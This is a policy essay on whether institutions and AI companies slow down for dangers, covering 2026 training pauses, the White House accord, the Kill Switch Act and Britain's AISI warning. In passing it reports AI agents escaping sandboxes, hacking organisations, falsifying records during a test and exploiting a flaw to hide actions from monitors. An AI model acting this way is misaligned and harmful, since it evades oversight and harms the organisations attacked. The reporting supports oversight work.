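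Once Covid-19 arrived, institutions did some things very well. The first people outside a trial received a fully tested vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But preparation for the next pandemic has been weak. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, but left its most contentious part, the rules for sharing virus samples and the vaccines made from them, for later talks. The United States had already begun to leave the organisation. That August the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although the first Covid-19 vaccines had used this technology.

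Yudkowsky and Soares give another example in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Before 2020, some biosecurity experts worried about experiments that make viruses deadlier or more infectious. Researchers still argue about whether a laboratory leak started the Covid-19 pandemic. A ban on the riskiest experiments would have affected few scientists and cost little, but in August 2025 this work was continuing around the world with few restrictions. The American government was at least moving to stop funding it. The British government tested all 23 of its emergency response capabilities in 2026 and, for the first time, had a team try to find faults in the results.

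### What the better outcomes have in common

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and a historian could dispute several of them.

| | Ozone | Asteroids | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the signal | A disputed theory until 1985 | Clear | Speculative | Unmistakable after 1945 | Clear by 2001 | Clear in general, wrong in detail |
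| Cost of restraint | Low, once substitutes existed | Very low | Low: a delay of months | High for a state with armed rivals | High | Low compared with a pandemic |
| Who must agree | A few producers, then most governments | One space agency | A small research field | A few hostile governments | Every large economy | Each government, for its own plans |
| Who bears the harm | Everyone | Everyone | Laboratory staff, then the public | Everyone, including leaders | Mainly the poor and later generations | Everyone, but mainly the old and ill |
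| Time available | Decades | Probably centuries | None: the experiments were ready | Decades for treaties, minutes in a crisis | Decades | Years to prepare, weeks to react |
| Result | Success | First target met, second missed | Rules kept, danger tiny | No use since 1945, large arsenals | Late and partial | Poor preparation, fast vaccines |

Institutions did well on ozone, asteroids and recombinant DNA, where reducing the danger required little sacrifice, and struggled with nuclear weapons and climate change, where it required a lot. This difference separates the cases better than any other. Covid-19 is the exception, because institutions were poorly prepared even though better preparation would have cost little compared with the pandemic. Requiring little sacrifice therefore seems to help a great deal without being enough by itself. People can also reduce the sacrifice required, as the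 makers of substitutes for CFCs did.

The number of parties also matters, but so do the relations between them. A single agency could search for asteroids, and a small group of scientists who mostly knew one another could agree to pause. Only a few governments had nuclear weapons, but agreement was harder because they were enemies, perhaps harder than it would have been among a larger number of friendly parties.

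Clear evidence of a danger seems to matter less than one would expect. The scientists at Asilomar acted on speculation, while the response to climate change was slow despite decades of strong evidence. Having plenty of time did not guarantee success either.

The table gives only limited support to the idea that leaders act when they share the danger. Shared danger may help explain why the superpowers never fought a nuclear war, but Covid-19 also threatened leaders, and they were badly prepared for it. The 2008 financial crisis, which Jonah Sinick examined for MIRI, hurt most businesses and apparently many powerful people, yet officials had ignored a regulator's warnings about excessive borrowing, and some of the risks were no agency's responsibility. Sinick called the crisis a small but significant challenge to the view that policy-makers will succeed with AI, though he was optimistic overall.

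### Where AI fits

The warning signs for AI are stronger than those at Asilomar. The heads of the leading developers describe the danger themselves, and in the Hugging Face breach, agents broke out of a test. But governments do not agree about the risk from AI the way they agreed about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, as several of the works in Hatz's review point out. Nobody can yet say which training run would produce an AI system that people can't control, whereas Berg and his colleagues could name the experiments that worried them.

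Official planning can leave out even serious risks. Mengesha and colleagues report that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, the basis for the risk register, excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Jones's cautious estimate of a 1% chance of extinction over two decades is about 1 in 2,000 a year, well above that minimum. The two-year limit would still exclude the risk if the danger lay in the 2030s.

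The sacrifice required depends on the kind of restraint needed. With independent tests, incident reports and a few months' delay, a developer would lose some money and perhaps its lead, which is closer to the sacrifice made at Asilomar than to that of replacing fossil fuels. A long halt would mean giving up the medicines and wealth that more capable AI might produce, as well as any military advantage. AI also has no equivalent of the CFC substitutes, which did the same job without the danger, because the general ability that makes a system valuable could also make it dangerous. Supporters of a halt might answer that existing models and specialised systems could provide many of the benefits, so restraint would require less sacrifice than it seems to.

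At the frontier, only a few companies and two main countries have to agree. They also depend on advanced chips, which are physical objects made through a concentrated supply chain, so some of the works in Hatz's review propose controlling chips much as governments control uranium. But chips aren't radioactive, and inspectors would find them harder to detect. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people can copy it cheaply. An agreement among the leaders could then fail to cover the people who pose the danger. Martin Rees, the astronomer, suspected that even a new Asilomar would be harder to arrange, because the original meeting involved a small field and today's scientists face stronger competition and more commercial pressure.

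The worst AI outcomes resemble nuclear war in that leaders would die with everyone else. Self-preservation may have stopped American and Soviet leaders from starting a nuclear war, but it did not stop them from building tens of thousands of warheads. They could recognise the final step, because somebody had to order a launch. An AI company may have no recognisable final step, because the training run that goes wrong could look much like the one before it. Each step towards that run could also be profitable.

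Estimates of the time available vary too much to give AI a firm place in the last row. If dangerous systems are twenty years away, governments have longer than the 13 years it took to agree on the Montreal Protocol. If they are two years away, only the scientists' response to recombinant DNA and the emergency work on Covid-19 vaccines would have been fast enough. The recombinant DNA response needed only a small research field to accept a short delay. The vaccine work began after the virus was already killing people, and it relied on many years of earlier research.

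Nuclear history also gives a reason not to leave safety until the last moment. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even an equally secure AI project would leak its key ideas. Rivals would stay close behind, so the leader would have very little time for safety research at the end.

These comparisons suggest that institutions will probably adopt the measures that require less sacrifice, especially if only a few companies need to cooperate. The comparisons give much less reason to expect a long halt, or an agreement that leaves one country permanently ahead, as the Soviet Union objected the Baruch Plan would. The optimists can accept this if the easier measures are enough to make AI safe, but if they aren't, the earlier successes are a poor guide to how institutions will handle AI.

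### How much six cases can prove

Six cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If we count ozone, asteroids and recombinant DNA as successes and the other three as failures, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 12% to 88%, even if the six cases were a random sample of all such dangers.

People who argue about AI choose cases they have heard of, and often ones that suit their argument, so the cases in the table are not a random sample. The record would look worse with the financial crisis in place of recombinant DNA, and better with smallpox in place of climate change. Smallpox was killing about 2 million people a year in the 1960s, until a global campaign eradicated it. The table was also written with hindsight. Replacing CFCs looks cheap now, but in the 1970s manufacturers warned that it would be ruinous.

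Cases of people acting long before a danger arrives are especially rare. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), AI Impacts spent 10 to 20 hours checking 20 leads on people who had tackled a problem at least a decade ahead. It found no clear example as far-sighted as Szilard, though six might qualify on further study. Asilomar isn't a clear example either, because Grace found almost no sign that the scientists there were preparing for risks more than 15 years away. AI Impacts could easily have missed good examples in such a short search. People also tend to forget dangers that somebody removed early, so foresight may be more common than it appears.

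Survivorship has the opposite effect on the nuclear case. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had ended in all-out war, far fewer people would be alive to study it, and a war that killed everyone would have left no historians. So most people who look back on such a crisis will find that their leaders avoided disaster, even if those leaders were reckless.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose we think it equally likely that Cold War leaders were careful, with a 95% chance of avoiding nuclear war, or reckless, with a 50% chance. If we treat their success like any other evidence, the probability that they were careful rises from 50% to about 66%.

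A peaceful Cold War is weak evidence that leaders were careful if a war would have left only a tenth as many people to look back. If the Cold War happened many times over, about 99.5% of the people looking back would see a peaceful record if leaders were careful, and about 91% would if leaders were reckless. Seeing such a record therefore raises the probability that leaders were careful from 50% to only about 52%. If a war would have left nobody, the probability would stay at 50%.

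Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction. Some think we should start by giving more weight to any hypothesis under which more people would exist to ask the question. In this example, that extra weight exactly cancels the correction and brings the figure back to 66%. Survivorship bias is much less of a problem for climate change or Covid-19, since billions of people are alive to record the failures.

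How leaders behaved during a crisis is better evidence than the fact that it ended peacefully. Sinick looked briefly at the Cuban missile crisis for MIRI and found many poor decisions before and during it. He thought that even if the chance of all-out nuclear war had been only about 1%, taking that risk counted against trusting elites with AI, because these leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid a war. He called this a guess that needed more thorough investigation.

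## Have AI companies slowed down when it cost them something?

Judging by their responses to earlier dangers, institutions seem to hold back fairly readily when they lose little by doing so. In 2026 the leading AI companies stood to lose more, because a developer that stops training gives its rivals time to catch up.

Several AI companies had made written promises in safety frameworks. A safety framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. In it, the developer states how it will test for those abilities and which safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases a model that has them. Keeping this promise requires little sacrifice while safeguards keep up with the models. If a model gains one of the listed abilities before the safeguards are ready, the developer has to stop or break its promise.

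### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

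This exception is defensible, because if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, a less careful one may build the same dangerous system a few months later. But it covers most of the situations Anthropic is likely to face. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are only a few months apart, so a company that pauses only when it is well ahead will seldom have to pause.

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, alongside its own policy. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as another weakness of such documents, because it shows that a company can submit one for the law and keep a different one "for real".

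By the end of August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training. The AI policy publication Transformer had earlier headlined its article about Anthropic's change "The end of voluntary pauses", which was premature.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which developers run tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning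 run until 28 August. It began rolling out a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the pause did not delay its release for long.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

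While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents escaped in several ways, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI fixed the problems it found and restarted training on 1 October.

The pause produced something useful, although outsiders can't tell whether 11 days was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

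On 28 September OpenAI halted the planned October rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This may have been the most expensive of OpenAI's three decisions, since it had already paid to build the model and gave up the sales.

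OpenAI later said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. The cost may have been lower than it sounds. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan earlier in September because it was short of computing power. A company in that position can use some of the computers freed by a training pause to serve paying customers.

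### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's first pause also came after incidents. On 30 July it announced that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, as shown by a review of 141,000 test runs. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

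Later in the year Anthropic held back models it had already trained. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It had tested the classifiers and found they were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Scripps News notes, however, that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced lines.

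On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. The company had decided that it needed better security for the model's weights, and better alignment, before it trained anything more powerful. It said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had led to the decision.

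Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It has also fixed over 18,000 security flaws it found in its own systems, according to Mathur, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Moving senior people is stronger evidence that a company is serious about safety than changing a date, because a company that only wanted good publicity would keep its best staff working on models.

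There is still room to doubt how much work has stopped. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) cites a note in which Amodei says smaller-scale research continues and will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. On LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on their later training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. The risk of exposure would deter an outright lie, but we still wouldn't know how much of the gap in pretraining was already scheduled.

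Anthropic will also experiment with a waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable successors. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has approved the model for internal use. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait should delay progress by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous model. It gives people two weeks to find faults in a new model before researchers use it to design the next one.

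| Action in 2026 | Length | What stopped | Did it follow an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Yes, the Hugging Face breach |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Higher-risk training environments | It came to light a month after Anthropic disclosed three break-ins |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Yes, a model reached the internet |
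| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | A release planned for October | No outside harm reported; its own researchers had concerns |
| Anthropic, finished models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | General release of new frontier models | No, the classifiers fell short in testing |
| Anthropic, next model | At least six weeks | Pretraining | No, according to Amodei |

The decisions at the top of the table were responses to trouble that had already happened. The last three are better evidence of foresight, but all came after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies. Both companies would probably have held back less without those break-ins.

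### How investors reacted

Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic went public. The company had raised about $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, and one might have expected its new shareholders to object.

Investors did not punish Anthropic when it delayed an AI model over safety concerns. Its shares rose about 7% at the opening (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed 15.9% higher at $106.45 (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At a market value of around $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of nearly $200 billion in one day. This is evidence against the view that investors will punish every safety delay.

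The rebound in Anthropic's shares does not establish that investors rewarded caution. Nolan reports that over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread in the industry that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours and some experts thought them overblown, but investors might have bought the shares because they believed them. The shares were also very volatile. Anthropic's value had touched $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then fallen by about a third, so a large rebound could have happened without any special cause.

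Even without the rumours, the cost of a six-week delay would have been hard to see in the share price. If the delay only pushes all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors discount those profits at 10% a year, the company should lose just over 1% of its value, or about $15 billion. Nobody could pick out a 1% effect in a share that moves by 16% in a day. A delay long enough to lose Anthropic its position could cost far more, and investors have not yet had to price one. We also can't tell from a rise after the announcement whether the prospect of shareholders' complaints had kept the delay short.

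### Whether rivals followed

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. They asked every other frontier developer to make the same commitment, but did not announce a new pause.

They proposed instead that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. To measure capability, they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other tests. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that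 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, so it was more than a hasty reply to Anthropic. OpenAI also published its own perplexity results over time, which it regards as commercially sensitive.

Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* criticizes the proposal, noting that Altman and Brockman mentioned neither laws nor government action and that OpenAI had announced more powerful models in the months after its pause. If a standard depends on every company agreeing, each has a reason to wait for the others.

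However, OpenAI had already matched one of Anthropic's earlier commitments, to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has since brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to thezvi, neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, because full access would expose trade secrets and is expensive and annoying to arrange. If so, this is a serious gap, because evaluators with full access could establish whether a pause is real.

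OpenAI may also have come closer to matching Anthropic than it appears. Its August and September pauses add up to about three and a half weeks, compared with Anthropic's six. The comparison is rough because the two companies stopped different kinds of work, but neither seems to have given the other much of a lead.

### What Amodei asked for

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Altman joined the call for a slowdown the same day, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

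Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since roughly the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors, and progress had become drastically faster. The Hugging Face breach also alarmed him. A group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet.

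Amodei thought that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that researchers now have plenty to study, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. This responds to Wei Dai's worry that the lessons of weak systems won't carry over to strong ones. It assumes that current models are similar enough to the dangerous ones to be worth studying, which Amodei did not prove.

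Under his plan, each company would first accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and finally their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the November delay, describes the law Amodei wants. Developers would have to assess risks before they train a model, before they use it internally and before they sell it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block dangerous ones. The law would also require embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one.

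Amodei considers two ways to pace AI development. A government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards improve. He prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to invest in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he proposes no values for the thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency. This is a large omission because a threshold set too high would not slow any company down.

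### Sincere requests or cheap warnings?

On a charitable reading, Amodei and Altman want everyone to slow down but don't think it would help much to do so alone. This position is consistent, because players in an assurance game hold back only if they trust the others to do the same. A reader on LessWrong illustrated Amodei's choice with hypothetical numbers. Suppose he thinks that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first, and only 60% if a rival does. He considers a 20% chance of disaster appalling, but stopping alone would then raise it to 40%.

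The trouble with this argument is that every developer can use it. If the heads of two companies each give themselves 80% and the other 60%, both will race, and at least one of them is wrong about who is safer. The argument also assumes that one company's choice doesn't affect its rival's speed. In thezvi's view, Anthropic's race to build superintelligence encourages others to race, so the whole field might slow down if Anthropic left the front.

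Amodei replies with what he calls the "Race to the Top". He says that when Anthropic adopts a good safety practice, talented people choose to work there because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators fits this account. But Amodei concedes that the method also works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. So he needs to show that a leader's extra influence is worth the extra speed, and he offers only his own judgement of Anthropic's record.

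On a less charitable reading, the warnings require little sacrifice because development goes on regardless. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought that AI's own help was a large part of the reason. At that speed, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress if it lost six weeks of the year. Six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

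Many people who worry about AI are not persuaded by Anthropic's conduct. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI gave up the planned release of a finished model. Anthropic moved scores of people away from the work that earns it money, and by Amodei's estimate six weeks is a large part of the gap between leading American companies. These sacrifices are bigger than a pure cynic would expect, but small enough that both companies kept their places at the front. One would expect this from leaders who sincerely fear the technology but fear losing the race a little more.

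Asking for a law is weaker evidence of sincerity than these acts, because a company can ask for one without expecting to get it. Amodei's requests are at least specific enough to hurt Anthropic if Congress granted them. He wants regulators to be able to block Anthropic's models, wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company that wanted only protection from smaller competitors would not need to ask for all of this.

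His position is least convincing on when Anthropic would stop altogether. He writes that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this. The old pause commitment at least tied stopping to the state of the company's safeguards. The new measures are voluntary experiments, according to Diario TI, and Anthropic can end them when it likes.

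January 2027 will be a better test of Anthropic's willingness to slow down than November 2026 was. If its safeguards are still below its new standard then, and OpenAI is training its next model at full speed, Anthropic will have to decide whether to extend a delay that has become much more expensive.

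## What have governments done?

Governments have done a good deal since the summer of 2026, though much of it consists of speeches, plans and voluntary agreements. Congress has not passed a federal safety law for frontier AI, so if Anthropic's safeguards still fall short in January 2027, nobody in Washington will be able to cite one and order the company to wait. Each government's response can be judged by how worried its leaders say they are, whether it can test models itself, whether its rules bind developers, and whether it enforces those rules.

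A government can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. Its testers need legal powers to see more than companies agree to show them, and its regulator needs testers to check what companies say their models can do.

### The White House

President Trump rejects the idea that AI needs new controls. In September 2026 he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China.

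In December 2025, Trump issued an order to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with varying state laws, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it. But in June 2026, seemingly because of the danger of cyberattacks, he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

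On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

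On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have convened the board committee.

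These dates will let outsiders see whether a company has set up what it promised, but not whether the measures work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. A company can therefore hire an auditor it likes and negotiate what the auditor sees, much as OpenAI did with the investigators of the Hugging Face breach.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Trump gave it the job of coordinating the government's effort to keep America in the lead, so a finding that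 those in the lead should slow down would fit poorly with that job.

The federal centre that tests frontier models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets only about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press (2026). Public First alone spent over six times as much on the midterm elections. Under most of his assumptions, Charles Jones would spend at least 1% of American GDP on reducing AI risk, which is about 31,000 times the centre's budget. Testing is only one kind of safety work, but no plausible total for the other kinds would make up the difference.

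The strictest federal rules in this area apply to chips, and the government has enforced them unevenly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) summarises a New York Times report on Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until lawyers for Nvidia, its supplier, contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, after the story had become a scandal. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

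### Two bills and what they would miss

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government an explicit power to stop a dangerous model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its terms.

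- **Coverage:** systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.
- **Duties:** companies must keep the ability to stop their systems, and must report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- **Powers:** the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.
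- **Penalties:** up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. It also covers only systems that the company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. If officials apply the revenue test to each new model separately, the bill would also miss models released this year, because they earned nothing last year, and the most capable models are usually the newest.

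The fines may also be too low. A company that defied an emergency order for six weeks would owe at most $840 million. Delaying all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks would reduce its market value by about $15 billion, on the rough estimate used earlier for its training delay. A company that cared only about money might pay the fine and carry on. Few companies would openly defy the Department of Homeland Security, though, because they also have government contracts and reputations to lose.

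The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks that cover whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would be a bad trade for anyone who expects states to go further than Congress.

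Trahan has since proposed a different deal, in which federal law would override only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, her revision would also require developers to disclose and audit their use of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to these changes by the start of December.

Other proposals range from modest to drastic. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could end up in a final law.

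### The votes needed

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so four Republican senators would have to join a united Democratic party. This is achievable because several Republican senators already want AI rules.

Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats now have at least 259 representatives, up from 250 in the early counts, so they would need at most 31 House Republicans instead of 40. They would still need 11 Republican senators, so the Senate remains the harder obstacle.

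80,000 Hours describes several ways to work around a veto. Measures such as whistleblower protections or a duty to secure model weights against theft might be popular enough to survive one. Congress can also attach measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Senators can question and reject nominees for posts that matter for AI. Committees can make company staff say under oath which models they are training and which embarrassing safety results they never published.

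Limits on chip sales to China find support most easily. Speaker Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both favour adding them to the defence bill. A larger American lead could give developers more time for safety work, but nothing in the chip proposals would make them use the time that way.

### The states

U.S. states have written the country's binding safety rules for frontier models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

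Unlike the Kill Switch Act, SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers have to assess the catastrophic risks of such use and send summaries to the state. But a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, except in tests designed to produce that behaviour. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, but some of the agents falsified records during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about whether that clause applied.

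California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI spent more than that on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity probably deters companies more than the fine does.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. OpenAI has proposed that Congress write both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This would extend protection to the whole country, but it would also take away the states' freedom to respond to later developments, which matters because Congress moves slowly. The November elections raised the number of Democratic governors to 30, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

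### Britain's warning

The British government has shown more concern than the American one and has a much stronger testing body, the AI Security Institute. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter from the institute's directors to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They told him that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

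According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups. It reported that Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

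AISI thinks AI research can become dangerous before it is fully automated. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. A mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Governments may also hear of new abilities late, because companies use their best models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

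AISI thinks AI could speed up its own development substantially in 2027, but the letter acknowledges that shortages of computing power or new training data, or AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, might prevent this. Much of the evidence also comes from the developers' own measurements. Even so, the government is not ignoring the danger, since it published this warning from its own experts.

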